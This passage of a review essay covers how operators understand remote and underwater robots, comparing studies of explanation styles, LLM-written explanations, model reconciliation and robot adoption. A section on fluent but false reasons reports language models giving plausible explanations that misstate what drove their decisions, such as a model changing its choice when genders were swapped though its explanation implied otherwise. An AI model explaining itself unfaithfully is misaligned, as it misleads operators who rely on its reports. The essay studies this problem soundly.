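| Understanding of what they were doing | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
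| Explanations worth reading | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Satisfaction with the answers | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Trust, out of 100 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 72.0 |

People who saw answers that listed all the possible reasons in few words rated both kinds of understanding significantly higher than either of the other groups did. The differences in the last three rows were not statistically significant. The researchers recommended this kind of answer. They suggested that these professionals already knew the details, so longer answers only gave them more to read.

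The group that saw one detailed reason at a time rated its understanding of how the vehicles work higher as the experiment went on, and by the third video its rating was the highest of all. This group had seen MIRIAM give one reason for the upward spiral and then replace it with another. The researchers thought this switch might explain the group's low trust. It might also have taught them that two causes can produce the same spiral. But the third video was also the only one with a "why not" question, and every group saw the videos in the same order. With seven people in the group, the rise could also be due to chance.

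The case for brief answers has larger problems. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it could compare styles but not show that any of them improved understanding. Participants rated whether the explanations had helped them, but never had to predict or diagnose anything. People may rate an answer higher because it is pleasant to read. Before watching the videos, participants had already rated their understanding of how underwater vehicles work at 6.2 out of 7, which left little room for improvement.

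The statistics are also doubtful. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues reported a test statistic of 17.8 for the average of the two understanding ratings. With one score from each of 21 people, a value that large would require almost everyone in one group to score higher than everyone in the next, but the spread of the ratings shows that the groups overlapped far more than that. The researchers probably counted each person's three ratings as if they came from three people, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

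By 2020, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues were summarising this experiment more cautiously, writing in the workshop proposal that the explanations had "marginally improved" operators' mental models of what the vehicles did and how they worked. Even this claim goes beyond the data. They mention measurements before and after the explanations, but the earlier questions were about how well people understood underwater vehicles in general and the later ones were about whether the explanations had helped, so the difference between the two would not measure improvement. The experiment does support the claim that experienced people preferred short answers that kept the alternatives open.

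Less experienced people may prefer longer explanations. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), participants gave higher trust and satisfaction ratings to explanations with richer, more usable information about how a robot avoided obstacles. These ratings did not test what participants had understood.

### Naming the cause or retelling the events

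In 2023, Robb and colleagues ran a stronger experiment that checked whether people were right about what a robot had done. Online, 238 lay participants each watched seven videos of a simulated inspection robot moving around a gas station. Two missions succeeded and five failed because of faults such as a low battery. After each video, participants chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence. They then read an explanation presented as the robot's and answered both questions again.

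There were five kinds of explanation, and each participant saw only one kind.

| Explanation | Example for a low battery | Correct diagnosis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | It was going from A to B | Little change | Little change |
| Failed action | It could not follow its path | Slightly worse, not significant | Little change |
| Failed action and history | It set out, slowed to a stop and could not continue | Slightly worse, not significant | Higher |
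| Failed action and cause | It could not follow its path because it was low on power | Better | Higher |
| Failed action, history and cause | It set out, then slowed to a stop because it was low on power | Better | Higher |

The two explanations that gave the cause improved diagnosis significantly compared with the three that did not. A history without the cause made people more confident but not more accurate. It described only what they had just watched, and a robot that slows to a stop could have a low battery or several other faults. Reading their own observations in the robot's words may have felt like confirmation of what they already believed. The nursing staff with the patrol robot had also grown surer of wrong answers, but over several weeks rather than after reading a few sentences.

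The better diagnoses are less impressive because the explanation contained the answer. Anyone who reads that the robot was low on power can pick "low battery" from a list. Participants did not have to predict how the robot would behave the next time its battery ran down, so the experiment tested whether they had taken in a fact about one mission more than whether they had a better model of the robot.

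The explanations were adapted from *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021), which studied how people help a robot recover from a fault. A related paper, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), gave non-experts the harder task of choosing a remedy for a robot that had failed to pick up or place an object. People chose the right remedy more often when an explanation described the circumstances of the failure than when they had none. This is better evidence that stating the cause helps people act, though it did not help everyone.

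Trust was highest when the explanation combined the history with the cause, and significantly higher than when it gave only the goal or the failed action. Robb and colleagues argued that such explanations could help rebuild trust after an error. But they wrote every explanation by hand to match the fault in the video. They did not test explanations that gave a false cause, which might have raised trust and confidence just as much.

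### Explanations written by language models

The Heriot-Watt group began using language models because handwritten explanations cover only the situations that somebody thought of in advance, while language models can write about any combination of vehicle states. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) recorded simulated missions of surface and underwater vehicles. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write 8,051 explanations of the recorded states, then used these to train three smaller models to do the same.

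The researchers wanted three kinds of explanation. A causal explanation gives the reason for what the vehicle is doing, a counterfactual one describes what the vehicle would do if something changed, and a contrastive one gives the reason it is not doing something else. They tested the effect of each kind on 21 people from the robotics industry and universities, who watched mission videos and answered questions with three options each.

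| Questions about | Causal | Counterfactual | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's internal state | 68% | 56% | 36% |
| Its position and surroundings | 47% | 77% | 78% |
| The reasons for its decisions | 100% | 55% | 76% |
| All questions | 76% | 60% | 70% |

Gavriilidis and colleagues compared these results with the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and concluded that the explanations improved situation awareness. A fairer comparison would have been with people who watched the videos without explanations, since the videos must have revealed a good deal. Part of the difference in scores between the causal explanations and the others may come from how people received them, because the causal ones appeared automatically as captions, while participants had to select a question to see the others. Even so, the perfect score on decisions suggests that people readily absorb a reason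 when they do not have to ask for it.

In a second test, the same people saw maps of three situations and chose the explanation that best conveyed the vehicle's state, without knowing who or what had written each one. They preferred the experts' templates in 70 per cent of cases and the language model's text in 15 per cent. Each situation had two templates and only one text from the model, so random choices would also have favoured the templates, though by less. The models were small ones from 2023, and operators would probably like text from current models better.

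It is harder to establish whether the reasons are true. The researchers measured what share of the places, states and behaviours in an explanation also appeared in the vehicle's data. For the best model, 86 to 90 per cent did, depending on the kind of explanation. This check would detect the word "fast" when the vehicle's speed was moderate, but would not detect a false reason if the facts it cited were correct. For example, an explanation could correctly mention a nearby obstacle and a turn to the north-west, but wrongly give the obstacle as the reason for the turn. The training examples had a similar weakness because GPT-3.5 wrote their reasons from lists of vehicle states and a few instructions.

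In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn a robot's sensor data and actions into a running narrative. They found that the narrative made recovery from failures more efficient.

### Fluent but false reasons

*Multimodal Coherent Explanation Generation of Robot Failures* (2024) describes a robot that failed to turn on a television. A language model generated the explanation that the robot could not find the remote control. This would be a sensible guess about a person, but the robot's observations at the moment of failure did not support it. The paper attributes the mismatch to the model's training on human-written text, which gave it a different picture of the world from the robot's. An operator who believed the explanation might look for the remote control.

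Language models' explanations of their own decisions are also unreliable. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the parts of a question that most affected a model's answer with the parts that appeared in its explanation. The two did not always match, and the paper warns that plausible but inaccurate explanations can make users overconfident.

Explanations did help in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), where language models tried to predict what other models would do in slightly altered situations. Seeing the other models' explanations corrected between 11 and 36 per cent of the wrong predictions. Some explanations were still highly misleading. In one dilemma about whether a car should swerve, a model changed its decision when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, although its explanation implied that it would not. Because the predictors were also models, a human operator might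 gain more or less from the same explanations.

Some newer robots use a single model that writes a plan in words and then produces the movements. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between such a plan and the physical result a "faithfulness gap". *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that, in a driving model, better reasoning in words did not consistently go with better driving. An operator may therefore be wrong to treat the plan as an explanation of why the robot moved, even if the robot wrote the plan first.

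Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people notice wrong answers. They gave 125 high school graduates science and mathematics problems with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong, and paid them for judging the answers correctly. Most participants could not solve the problems alone, so their position was similar to that of an operator who cannot inspect a robot.

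| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it is correct | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues described one-sided arguments and full reasoning as persuasive but not informative. This is a little too harsh, because both raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. But only arguments both for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers by more than a point or two, and with 25 people in each group, even that difference is uncertain.

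Like the two-sided arguments, MIRIAM's lists of possible reasons present an alternative. An assistant could also show the operator the evidence against each reason. For a vehicle that has spiralled up, it might report that a GPS fix is due but that the vehicle stopped rising at 5 metres, which fits a safe travelling depth better.

Another remedy is to restrict what the language model can draw on. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) represented a robot's or program's behaviour as a path through a decision tree, then had a language model put that path into words. This produced much less invented content than giving the model other descriptions of the behaviour. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) started instead from an ontology, a formal description of the things in a domain and how they relate,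 but acknowledged that a user study was still needed.

Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, combined several language models with an ontology to check whether a vehicle could carry out a mission, to plan the mission, and to run it in simulation with the operator involved. Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, report that much of the work in sea trials goes into diagnosing faults and interpreting the vehicles' data. They propose using language models for this work, with access to the vehicle's state, alarms and logs, and leaving control to conventional software.

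Giving a language model access to logs should do more to prevent invented sensor readings than invented reasons. A log may show when a vehicle surfaced but not which rule made it surface, so the model's explanation would be a guess, much like those of MIRIAM's expert. If the control software also logged the rule behind each decision, the model could quote it and the operator could check it.

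## A search team with an out-of-date map: computing what the operator does not know

MIRIAM based its answers on what the vehicle was doing and ignored what the operator already believed. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues at Arizona State University started from those beliefs. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), they argued that a robot's plan puzzles people when it is the best plan given what the robot knows but not given what they know. They proposed that the robot work out where its knowledge differs from theirs and correct the differences that matter to the plan, a process they called model reconciliation.

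In later papers, the group applies the idea to search after a disaster. A robot explores a damaged building while a human commander directs the operation from outside. Both start with the same blueprint. The robot updates its map as it finds rubble in some corridors and new gaps in some walls, but the commander's map doesn't change. Eventually the robot picks a route that makes no sense on the commander's map.

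### Two models and a set of corrections

In this work, a model is a formal description of a planning problem. It lists what is true at the start, the goal, and the actions the robot can take, with the conditions, effects and cost of each. Nobody carries such a list in their head. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) stress in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that the "human's model" is only the robot's approximation of what the person believes.

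Call the robot's model R, the human's model H and the robot's plan π. C(π, R) is the cost of the plan according to R, and a plan that cannot work has an infinite cost. An explanation E is a set of corrections to H that satisfies three conditions:

- H′ = H + E, so H′ is the human's model after the corrections
- C(π, R) = the lowest cost of any plan in R
- C(π, H′) = the lowest cost of any plan in H′

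The robot's plan was already the best one according to its own model, R, and after the corrections it is also the best one the human can think of. Every correction must agree with R. The researchers pointed out that without this rule the robot could explain its plan with convenient falsehoods. Corrections that follow the rule can still be false, because R may be wrong and corrections only move the human's model towards it.

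### A route that costs nine

Suppose the robot takes a route around the outside of a building that lasts 9 minutes. The commander knows this route but thinks the robot could get there faster through a corridor, in 4 minutes, or up the stairs, in 6. She doesn't know that rubble has blocked the corridor or that this robot can't climb stairs. She also thinks the battery is at 80 per cent when it is at 60, but either level is enough for all three routes.

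| What the robot corrects | Best route in the commander's model | How much worse the robot's route looks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Corridor (4) | 5 |
| Corridor | Stairs (6) | 3 |
| Stairs | Corridor (4) | 5 |
| Corridor and stairs | Robot's route (9) | 0 |
| Corridor, stairs and battery | Robot's route (9) | 0 |

If the robot mentions only the rubble, the commander will wonder why it didn't take the stairs. If it corrects her beliefs about both the rubble and the stairs, she will have no better route to suggest than the one it took. Mentioning the battery too wouldn't change that, so the smallest complete explanation has two corrections.

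In the first version of the theory, from 2017, an explanation only had to make the robot's plan look less bad, so the rubble alone would have counted, because it cuts the gap from 5 to 3. Chakraborti and colleagues called an explanation "complete" if it closed the gap entirely. By 2021, the definition of an explanation included closing the gap.

A narrower question can also need a shorter answer. If the commander asks just why the robot didn't use the corridor, telling her about the rubble is enough, because the robot only has to show that its plan is better than the one alternative she named.

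Whether the battery matters depends on the plan. If the commander had believed the charge was too low for the longer route, she would have thought the plan impossible, and the robot would have had to correct her. If she still thinks the robot has the missing 20 per cent, she could later send it on an errand it can't finish. The method finds only what she needs to know to accept this plan, which may be much less than she needs to know to make the next one.

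### Explanations that last

New information can also undo a minimal explanation. Suppose there is a fourth route, through a yard, that would cost 7. The commander believes the gate to the yard is locked and the yard is clear, but the gate is open and the yard is flooded. Despite both mistakes, she is right that the robot can't go that way, so the robot doesn't need to mention either one.

Then a firefighter tells her that the gate is open. This is true, but in her model the yard route now works and costs 7, so the robot's route looks wrong again.

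A monotonic explanation prevents this by ensuring that the robot's plan remains the best one in the human's model whatever further true corrections she receives. Here the shortest such explanation covers the corridor, the stairs and the flood. It still leaves out the gate and the battery, since neither could now change her mind about the route.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrated the same problem with Fetch, a robot with one arm and a torso that moves up and down. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Its tucking action does both, but a new user may know of neither requirement and see the tuck as a wasted step. The minimal explanation is that the arm must be tucked before the robot moves. If the user later learns that the torso must also be down, the plan looks faulty, because the user still doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso.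 The lasting explanation is that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it.

Neither version mentions toppling, so both add to the user's functional model but not to a structural one. Likewise, the commander learns that the robot can't climb stairs but not why, so she can't judge whether it could manage a ramp.

### Finding the smallest explanation

To find the shortest complete explanation, the computer starts with the human's model and tries each correction alone, then in pairs, then in threes, until the robot's plan is the best one according to the corrected model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a 2024 overview of the field, describes this as a search through the models a person could hold after learning something true about the robot. To find a lasting explanation, the computer starts with the robot's model instead and looks for the largest set of facts that the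 explanation can safely leave out.

Both searches are slow because the computer must solve a new planning problem to check each candidate. In tests on standard puzzles, the researchers deleted parts of the robot's model at random to create an imaginary human's model. With three differences between the models, the search for a minimal explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds on block-stacking problems. With ten differences, it took from 48 seconds to almost two hours. A commander waiting for an answer would need one of the group's faster approximations, which don't guarantee that the explanation is complete.

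The explanations also shrank by different amounts. In the block-stacking problems, two or three corrections out of ten were enough, and in a problem about a planetary rover, one or two were. In a delivery problem with five differences, the robot had to mention four or all five. Deleting facts at random is also a poor imitation of human error, because real operators have false beliefs as well as gaps in their knowledge, and their mistakes tend to be related.

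### Trying it on people

Two years later, in a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues ran two experiments with maps of a damaged building.

In the first, 22 people played the robot. Each had an accurate map, a planned route and a teammate's faulty map, and had to correct the faulty map until the teammate could see that the route was correct and the best available. They did this for 12 routes. The 12 people who got only these instructions mostly corrected everything, including details that did not affect the route. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and mostly gave minimal explanations.

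The researchers predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details without prompting, and reported that this prediction failed. The maps differed in only a few places, so correcting every difference took little effort. People may also have had a good reason to correct them all, since a teammate with an accurate map can handle the next route without help. The experiment can't show that people naturally explain plans by correcting beliefs, because it told them to mark up a map. Many added written comments anyway, and they agreed more readily that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some compared the costs of different routes, which the listener would have to work out if given only a list of corrections.

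In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander in a game. They saw a route the robot proposed and a map that might be out of date, and had to judge whether the route was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation, which appeared as changes to the map. The researchers also told players they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although the game contained no impossible routes.

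People who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly. When an incomplete explanation showed only that the route would work, they tended to notice that a better one might exist. Most also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. These results are encouraging for the theory, but the analysis of correct answers covered only people who had asked for an explanation, so it doesn't show how well they would have judged without one. They also had the corrected map in front of them, which made the task easier than having to remember an hour later which corridor had collapsed.

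The requests for explanations fit the theory less well. About a third of the time, people asked for one even though the robot's route was the best on their own map. About 40 per cent of the time, they did not ask when the route was worse than one they could have found on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this mostly to the limits of human reasoning, since the theory assumes people plan as well as the computer does. Some players may have trusted the robot or wanted to save the 5 points.

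For a remote operator, the greater worry is not asking for an explanation when one is needed. A robot that explains its route only when asked will leave many wrong beliefs uncorrected, because the operator has seen nothing odd and has no reason to ask.

### What the robot would have to know about the commander

All of this assumes the robot knows what the human believes. The 2017 paper took the human's model as given and acknowledged that a real robot would have to learn it. The assumption is most reasonable in the search setting, where everyone begins with the same blueprint and the robot can keep a record of what it has found. Even there, the robot can be wrong about what the commander believes, because the commander hears things from other people, misses messages and forgets.

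The route that costs 9 shows how a wrong guess can make an explanation fail. Suppose the robot's estimate of the commander's model leaves out her belief that it can climb stairs. The only mistake it attributes to her is then about the corridor, so it reports the rubble and computes that the explanation is complete. She is left wondering about the stairs and may decide that the robot plans badly, but nothing in the robot's calculation reveals the failure.

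Sreedharan and colleagues offered two replies. In the first, the robot lists the beliefs the commander may or may not hold and looks for an explanation that works in every case. In one of their examples, four such uncertainties give 16 possible combinations of beliefs, but the robot needs to check only two models. In the most permissive, every doubtful passage is open and the robot has every doubtful ability. In the most restrictive, those passages are closed and the robot lacks those abilities. If the plan is optimal in the permissive model, no stricter model can contain a better one. If it also works in the restrictive model, it works in all of them.

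With the stairs in doubt, mentioning only the rubble fails this test because the permissive model still has a route costing 6, so the robot mentions the stairs as well. It will therefore sometimes tell the commander what she already knows, which the researchers thought could annoy people and reduce their trust.

Their other solution is to have the robot ask the commander what she knows. If she says she knows the robot can't climb stairs, it can leave that out. This resembles the acceptance step in Stubbs's proxy, except that here the robot checks with the human. But asking takes time, and the robot can ask only about doubts that somebody has already listed for it.

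That restriction is serious. An operator might think that the inspection robot stops at gratings because metal disturbs its compass. If the robot's planning model contains no compass, it cannot represent that belief, so the robot could neither uncover it with a question nor correct it with a cautious explanation. The robot could truthfully report that it treats gratings as impassable, and the operator would agree and still blame the compass.

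Language models may loosen this restriction. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* calls it unrealistic to expect users to supply their whole mental model. Its system gives a language model the user's question and the robot's information, such as its database of objects, and has it predict where the user's mental model differs from the robot's. A question like "why didn't you take the stairs?" reveals a lot about what the user believes. The approach needs no written model of the user, and it can explain disagreements about the state of the world as well as about the best plan. However, the prediction may be wrong, and the correction is no longer guaranteed to be sufficient.

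Another criticism, from *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), is that explanations may not need the robot's plan to be the best possible. Hybrid systems combine separate steps with quantities that change continuously, such as a robot's battery charge as it drives, and no procedure can find the best plan for them in every case. People also often accept a plan that is good enough. Sreedharan and colleagues allowed for this by suggesting that a plan could count as explained once it came within a set margin of the best.

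### Robots that share a model

The reconciled map is meant to help the commander and the robot work better as a team. Psychologists who study human teams use the term "shared mental models" for team members' similar understandings of the task and the team. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, says that research has linked good shared models to better performance in human teams, but that it remains unclear how such models form between people and machines and how to measure them.

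In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020) gave a group of robots a shared store of knowledge for coordinating their work, and compared human-robot teams with and without it in a three-dimensional simulation. A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates* by Edgar, Aygun and colleagues, reports that the teams with the shared store did better overall. The follow-up set out to test whether teams improve further when the robots also act on their own initiative.

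The robots shared the store with one another, so the teams may have improved because the robots stopped getting in each other's way, without the person understanding them any better. The result therefore doesn't show that correcting an operator's mental model improves the team. If coordination between the robots does explain the improvement, that is still useful for remote operations, since operators have less to understand when robots coordinate among themselves.

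### Learning when a machine is wrong

*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports more direct evidence from a large online study in which people played a game with an AI partner. Those who won more often also had better estimates of the partner's abilities. Good estimates may have helped them win, or winning may have shown them more of what the partner could do. The paper also argues that to form a suitable mental model, people need to study a system's behaviour as well as understand its technology.

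*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) had online workers watch objects pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin advised them on whether each one was defective. They could accept the advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The experiment gave workers no way to learn to spot defects themselves, so they could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

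On average, the workers came closer to the best possible choices as they went on, but their progress was uneven. For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust it on those too. After one more mistake with a red circle, she seems to have combined the two lessons, and from then on she overruled Marvin on all small circles. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

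Teams did better when the errors followed one simple rule (red squares, for example) than when they followed two (red squares and small circles). They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. Errors that always occurred under the same conditions were easier to learn than errors that occurred only some of the time. A team can therefore do much better with one system than with another that is equally accurate. *Navigating AI Errors*, published in July 2026, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of error.

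The experiment supports the claim that better mental models make better teams, but its design partly ensured that result, because the task rewarded only one skill, knowing Marvin's weaknesses. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which may have removed some who tried and failed to learn. The workers found out after every choice whether Marvin had been right, whereas the scientists directing Zoë had no such quick, clear feedback.

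Most of these studies took place on screens, and people may think differently about a robot they meet in person. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), 28 people guarded computer servers on a university campus with the help of patrol robots, half in the real buildings and half in a close digital copy. Workload differed significantly between the groups. From interviews and what people said during the task, the researchers also found differences in their strategies, their mental models of the robots and the kind of trust they placed in them. Tests done only in simulation may therefore be misleading about how people work with real robots, though this is less of a concern for remote operators, who also know the real robot through a screen.

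### When an update makes the team worse

Knowledge of a machine's faults goes out of date when the developers change the machine. Under Marvin's pay rates, an improvement can then cost money. For example, a batch of 100 objects might include ten small circles and five large squares. The old version is wrong about all the small circles, and the worker has learned to overrule it on them.

| Version | Accuracy | Worker overrules it on | Earnings |
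|---|---|---|---|
| Old: wrong on 10 small circles | 90% | Small circles | $3.60 |
| New: wrong on 5 large squares | 95% | Small circles | $2.60 |
| New: wrong on 5 large squares | 95% | Large squares | $3.80 |
| New: wrong on 5 of the 10 small circles | 95% | Small circles | $3.60 |

The first new version makes half as many errors, but they occur where the worker has learned to trust it, so her earnings fall by more than a quarter until she notices. The other new version is just as accurate and does no harm, because its errors occur where she already expects them.

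Ordinary retraining can produce the harmful kind of update, since a developer who aims only for higher overall accuracy may introduce errors on cases the old version handled correctly. Developers can reduce these errors by giving them extra weight during training.

The same thing could happen with the inspection robot. Its makers might respond to complaints by having it ignore gaps narrower than 10 centimetres. It would then cross most gratings without stopping and make fewer needless halts. But an operator who had relied for years on it stopping at every gap might send it across broken decking, where a wheel could drop into a 9-centimetre gap.

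Model reconciliation would also have the most information to draw on when a robot is updated, because the makers have full descriptions of the old and new versions, and an experienced operator's beliefs probably resemble the old one. The makers could compute which of the operator's usual routes the change affects and mention only what is relevant to those routes. For the inspection robot, the message would be one sentence about narrow gaps, sent before the operator's first shift on the new software.

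## Nuclear and offshore sites: whether poor understanding slows the adoption of robots

An operator who knows what an update has changed can keep using the robot safely. It is harder to show that this understanding makes sites more willing to use robots. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues claimed that unclear mental models can slow adoption because an operator may have to understand several robots that work in different ways, some of which keep changing their behaviour. If only highly skilled people can do this, fewer sites will be able to run the robots.

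Researchers could test whether poor understanding slows adoption by teaching operators at some sites how a robot works inside, giving operators elsewhere the usual training, and comparing how much each site used the robot over the next year or two. Purchasing records would also help if they showed managers turning down a robot because their operators couldn't understand it. The existing evidence is less direct, and comes from a nuclear accident, interviews, a survey and some small experiments.

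### Fukushima Daiichi

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out all power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Hydrogen explosions damaged three reactor buildings, and radiation made them too dangerous for people to enter and inspect. *Emergency response to the nuclear accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants* (Yoshida, Kawatsuma and colleagues, 2012) describes the decision to send in robots.

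Japan already had robots for such an emergency. After a nuclear accident at Tokai-mura in 1999, a government research institute had built four and packed them into two containers for transport. But the robots also needed two large diesel generators, which had to travel on separate trucks.

According to *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident*, unmanned construction machines and robots from the United States and Sweden surveyed the area outside the buildings and cleared rubble. Two Japanese robots, Quince and JAEA-3, surveyed the inside. American PackBots had also entered reactor buildings in April.

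Quince was a tracked rescue robot from Tohoku University, the Chiba Institute of Technology and the International Rescue System. Its developers at fuRo, a robotics centre in Chiba, had designed it to survey disaster sites, including those with radiological or nuclear hazards, in place of firefighters. The plant's owner, TEPCO, supplied the operators, and the developers trained them. Because thick concrete blocks radio signals, Quince trailed a communication cable. According to Nuclear Engineering International, its control screen had seven camera views, including one of the cable winder, and showed how much cable the robot had let out.

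In October 2011, the first Quince was descending through the unit 2 building when its cable failed, and the crew had to leave it on the third floor. The operators presumably knew that a robot controlled through a cable stops when the cable fails. But they could not easily see what was happening to the cable on the stairs behind the robot, a problem of situation awareness, and they had no other way to reach the robot, a hardware problem. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which sent its own robots to the plant, also names the control cable as a constraint on their work.

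*Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* lists organisation and the scheme for operating the robots as major lessons. These may include operator training, but they also include trucks and generators. TEPCO also put Quince to work with newly trained operators, so an urgent enough need can evidently lead an organisation to use a robot even when its operators have little experience with it.

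Germany's nuclear emergency service, KHG, trains its operators in advance. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) describes an exercise in which operators first learned about the robots' physical characteristics, capabilities and driving behaviour, then about the camera views and the basic functions of the controls, before carrying out two realistic missions. This training gives operators a mostly functional model of the robot. KHG also sends a small camera robot behind the main one on every mission, which gives the operator some of the view a person standing beside the main robot would have.

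### What experienced operators want to know

Experienced operators say they need to understand their machines. *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (2023) reports interviews with 13 people in Britain and the United States who regularly used remote manipulator arms. Four maintained nuclear reactors, three worked underwater, three disposed of explosives and three were surgeons. The researchers gave each requirement the operators mentioned 3 points if a trustworthy system must have it, 2 if it should, 1 if it could and −3 if it should not.

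The only requirement that averaged more than 2 points across the four fields, the threshold for a mandatory one, was that operators have a thorough engineering understanding of the system's capabilities, limitations and quirks. One bomb disposal operator said this "differentiates between a user and a good user". Operators also wanted fault messages to give causes. If they learn that a motor is overheating because they are gripping too hard, for example, they know what to do about it.

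The surgeons were the exception. They wanted to know what their robots could do, but were content to leave how the robots worked to the manufacturer's experts. One said that an engineer was often on hand to fix and explain errors. This counts against the claim that poor understanding slows adoption, because surgeons have adopted robots without much of a structural model of their own. A nuclear site could also keep an engineer on call, though the scientists directing Zoë had engineers in the room and still misunderstood the rover for days.

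Everyone interviewed already used a robot, so the interviews cannot show what keeps robots out of other workplaces. Most of the interviewees outside surgery were also trained engineers, who might be expected to value engineering knowledge.

Some of their objections had little to do with understanding. The nuclear operators and surgeons considered near-instant control essential, and some said they would refuse to use a system with a delay. Underwater crews were more tolerant of delay. One crew had worked for a time with a fault that delayed the arm by about two seconds, and had still learned to replace components.

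### When the hardware is poor

Hardware can also matter more than what the operator knows. In *Breaking Down the Barriers* (Audonnet, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024), 74 people, mostly non-experts, used robot arms to stack three cubes into a tower as many times as they could in ten minutes.

| Robot and controls | Country | Average towers built | Rated ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR5e, handheld controller | Japan | 10.50 | 3.72 |
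| Baxter, handheld controller | UK | 3.25 | 3.32 |
| UR3, sensor glove | UK | 1.03 | 2.19 |

The UR3 had a short reach and a weak gripper that sometimes dropped the cubes, and its users were the most frustrated. People using the UR5e built three times as many towers as people using Baxter, but did not rate the task as significantly easier. The researchers had not told participants how many towers were possible. Without such a benchmark, a new operator may not realise that a robot is performing badly.

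The Japanese participants also had a more positive attitude to robots, which Audonnet and colleagues linked to culture and greater exposure to robots. But these participants answered the questionnaire after using the UR5e, the robot that worked best, which may have influenced their attitude as much as living in Japan did. The operators in both countries also stood near their robots, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of distance.

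### Whether distance lowers trust

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues cite two sources for their statement that remote robots often inspire less trust than nearby ones. In *The Effect of Presence on Human-Robot Interaction* (Bainbridge and colleagues, 2008), a humanoid robot, either in the room or on a video screen, asked people to move books. People cooperated with ordinary requests in both cases, but they were more likely to obey an odd request, to throw books in the bin, when the robot was in the room. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed 33 experiments and found that people generally saw robots more positively, and were more persuaded by them, when the robots were physically present.

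These results do not carry over well to industrial operators. Bainbridge's participants took instructions from a robot, whereas operators give instructions to one. People may also obey a strange request out of politeness or social pressure. An operator deciding whether to send a robot down a flight of stairs has to judge whether it can manage them, and finding the robot likeable does little to help with that judgment.

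Capy, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *From Canada to Japan*, tested the effect of distance on people who controlled the robots themselves. Twenty-four participants in Canada, mostly students, moved a bottle 40 centimetres with a robot arm in the same room and with another about 10,000 kilometres away in Japan. They watched both on a monitor. Workload did not differ significantly between the two, nor did ratings of safety and responsiveness. Among participants' ratings of the robots, only competence differed significantly, averaging 4.87 out of 7 for the local robot and 4.46 for the remote one.

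Even that difference may not come from distance. The two robots were different models, the remote one responded about a second late, and 75 per cent of participants completed the task with it, compared with 96 per cent with the local one. But 24 people are too few to establish that distance has no effect, and the questionnaires did not measure trust directly. Still, the results suggest that distance matters little to first impressions when people see both robots on the same kind of screen. If so, better displays might help remote operators more than moving them closer to the robot.

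Distance between operators may matter more. Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, had eight pairs of non-experts respond to a disaster in a simulated nuclear plant. One person used a drone with a sensor to find a radiation source, and the other used a ground robot with an arm to shut the source off by turning a valve. The pair then had to find a dummy and bring it to safety. Each pair did this sitting together with a shared display, apart with a shared display, and together with separate displays.

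| | Together, shared display | Apart, shared display | Together, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 293 seconds | 352 seconds | 385 seconds |
| Collisions per mission | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Situation awareness | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| Rated mutual understanding | 5.81 | 5.51 | 4.19 |
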